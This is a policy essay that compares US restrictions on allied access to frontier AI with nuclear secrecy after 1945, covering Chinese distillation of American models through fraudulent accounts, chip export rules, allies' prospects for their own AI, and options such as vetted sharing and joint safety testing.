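The companies hid their requests by spreading them across accounts, cloud providers and resellers. Lawfare reports Anthropic's estimate that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. The labs had already found ways around geographic restrictions, so a ban on all foreigners would mainly have pushed them to pose as Americans. CyberScoop dates one White House accusation about Fable 5 to June, when the model had been on general sale for only three days before the order. If the date is right, the order came too late even though it followed the release so quickly.

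*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November carried by AsiaOne, examines distillation in China using more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to train Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5-72B model. The researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

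A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official had an interest in defending American controls, and the others in defending the developers' reputation. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the gap it closed. The Shanghai project also suggests a limit to the official's explanation, because its 10,750 examples added skills to a large model that Alibaba had needed its own engineers and a great many chips to build.

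The practice has military uses too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Like Soviet espionage, distillation tells a follower what works and spares it some dead ends, though the follower still has to find the expensive input, which was uranium for the Soviets and is computing power for Chinese developers. But Soviet scientists could build a bomb from one good description, whereas a company that relies on distillation needs access to each new American model. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S.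 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That is plausible, though he was also trying to discourage buyers of Chinese models.

The United States has been inconsistent about chips. In January 2026 it began considering sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In May it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, after questions about how such companies had obtained chips in countries like Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported.

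Chinese companies could also rent computing power without importing anything. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said would stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

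This record partly supports the nuclear warning. Chinese developers have found other channels, and cutting off allied users would have closed few of them. But chip controls restrict the input that distillation cannot replace, so they probably slow Chinese developers. American analysts could still underestimate the supply of smuggled, rented or Chinese-made chips, as the CIA did with Soviet uranium.

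### Whether allies could build their own

American pressure gives allies a motive to build their own AI. Chatham House (2026) finds that worry about dependence is pushing more countries to develop their own AI capabilities and "chokepoints", meaning supplies that others cannot easily do without. It thinks high defence spending and investment in AI with both civil and military uses may help smaller countries catch up. The French company Mistral has trained its own models since 2023.

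Britain and France needed only a motive to build their own bombs, because each could finish the job with its own money and engineers. Few people expect allies to be able to do the same in AI. Chatham House considers complete independence in AI unreachable for middle powers (loosely, influential countries other than the United States and China) because those two countries dominate the field. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the two hold a large share of the top researchers, computing power and investment.

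A bomb also stays useful longer than an AI model. Britain's copy of the Nagasaki bomb could still destroy a city in 1952, although the Americans had much better weapons by then. A model that defends computer networks becomes much less useful once attackers have a newer one.

The size of the problem depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, an ally that loses access can use published weights, as can everyone else, so a restriction achieves little. If the gap is large and progress is fast, which they call a "Chokepoint World", a restriction hurts allies badly and they can't catch up. Washington would then have its strongest incentive to restrict access, and most allies could not do as Britain did and independently build what they had been denied.

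Allies building their own frontier systems is therefore the part of the nuclear pattern least likely to repeat. They would probably develop useful national models somewhat behind the frontier and keep depending on American companies for the most demanding work. A restriction on allies would thus carry less risk for Washington than the McMahon Act did, since it is less likely to create a new independent power. It would be worse for the allies, because Britain at least emerged from its years of exclusion with weapons knowledge to trade in 1958.

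### The case for restricting allies

Secrets shared with allies have leaked before. Fuchs and Maclean passed American secrets to Moscow from British posts, and renting out data centres creates a similar risk today. Thailand, one of the five countries in the November chip rule, is a US treaty ally, and Singapore is a close military partner. Every additional government office or company with access to a dangerous model is another place where an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal a password. Copied weights would be worse, because nobody could revoke access to them.

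Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands also has benefits besides denying them to a rival. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, limiting the number of users reduces the chances of misuse. Having fewer developers would also make it easier to agree on rules for training, and limits on AI development would be easier to negotiate between two countries with frontier models than among eight.

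This case has some statistical support. *Importing the Bomb* (2009), by the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig, found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. This meant help with designing or making weapons, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. France helped Israel in this way and China helped Pakistan, and both recipients built bombs.

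Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) extended the argument to civilian nuclear assistance. Fuhrmann found that countries with civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. He reasoned that civilian help provides trained people and equipment that a government can later use to develop weapons. Advocates of restriction could make the same argument about AI, since a model that writes software for banks can also help people carry out cyberattacks on them.

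### Replies to that case

Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so statistics on proliferation cover few cases. Countries that want a bomb also look for help, which makes it hard to tell how much the help contributed. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argued that this was because such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. The same could hold for AI, where an ally that depends on American models has good reason to keep Washington's trust.

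Kroenig's findings also concern help that teaches or equips a country to make weapons. The closest AI equivalent to such help is sharing weights, chips and training methods. Hosted access transfers much less, and the developer can monitor customers' use and end their access. The findings therefore give a fair reason for caution about sharing weights, but little support for the June 2026 order, which cut off hosted users.

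France's help to Israel supports the case for restriction because it shows that a country with nuclear knowledge may pass it on. But it also supports the case for sharing. France had learned most of what it knew outside any partnership with Washington, so it had made few promises about what it could share, whereas Britain accepted limits on passing American information to third countries in return for the 1958 treaty. When the United States excludes an ally, it gives up some control over what that ally does next.

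The leaks of 2025 and 2026 also did not come mainly from close allies. The distillation allegations concern Chinese companies with false accounts, and the November chip rule names no country from the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. The security agencies called for sharing information about distillation with allies. German help, for example, makes it much easier to spot a Chinese company behind a reseller in Frankfurt.

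The concern about too many frontier developers is harder to answer. If having fewer developers would make AI safer, then restriction helps by leaving allies unable to afford their own frontier models. But that benefit depends on the remaining developers behaving well and on the United States and China agreeing to limits. Restriction also leaves allies exposed to risks they have no part in managing.

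### What the United States and its allies could do instead

Vetted sharing would let approved organisations in allied countries use the strongest models while the developer kept the weights. Anthropic was doing this in fifteen countries before the June order, so the idea is practical. Its main weakness is that the US government can end it with a letter. A treaty could require notice before a cutoff, as the 1958 treaty did, and allow immediate suspension only of an organisation caught misusing a model. Better identity checks would also help, because a developer that can tell a Danish hospital from a Chinese company posing as one can catch companies distilling its models and keep serving the hospital.

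Joint testing requires less of Washington, because testers need only temporary access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and evaluators in the United States use the institute's testing software. So American developers and officials get something in return, as they did from British weapons designers after 1958.

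The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. A White House request cut off its access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the report of that request to the restoration of access. They suggest the institute should also do work that does not depend on early access, such as setting standards for British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under pressure from Washington might then not sell there.

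Joint projects would give allies the most but are the hardest to keep going. In the Tech Prosperity Deal, signed in September 2025, Britain and the United States promised joint AI research and shared standards. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how the deal fell through almost immediately over farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks restarted in early 2026, but the disagreements over taxes and online safety remained. The deal was an informal memorandum without Congress behind it, as was the aide-mémoire that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled at Hyde Park, and both proved a weak basis for a joint programme.

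Middle powers could also cooperate with each other. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance this cooperation. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small groups of trusted countries with complementary strengths over pursuing independence, which none of them can reach. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada work together on deploying AI, which costs far less than training frontier models.

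A shared frontier model would be more ambitious, but it could fail as the European enrichment plant did when the Americans offered cheap uranium. Its members would be tempted to abandon it whenever Washington restored access to a better model. The project would probably survive only if they valued it as insurance and kept paying for it while American models were available.

Allies that have something the Americans need are in a stronger position. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that leverage over a chokepoint in the supply chain is useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. The Netherlands has such leverage through its chipmaking machines. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should make its continued access valuable to Washington and the developers, and prepare for losing it. In 1948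 Britain had this kind of advantage with its uranium ore but got little for it. An ally that bargains with chips or testing expertise should ask for specific access, in writing, for a fixed number of years.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but only if the United States and China take part. Allies would be wise to negotiate their own access separately from any such agreement. In 1946 Congress made the exchange of industrial atomic information wait for international safeguards, and Britain was still waiting after it had built its own reactors.
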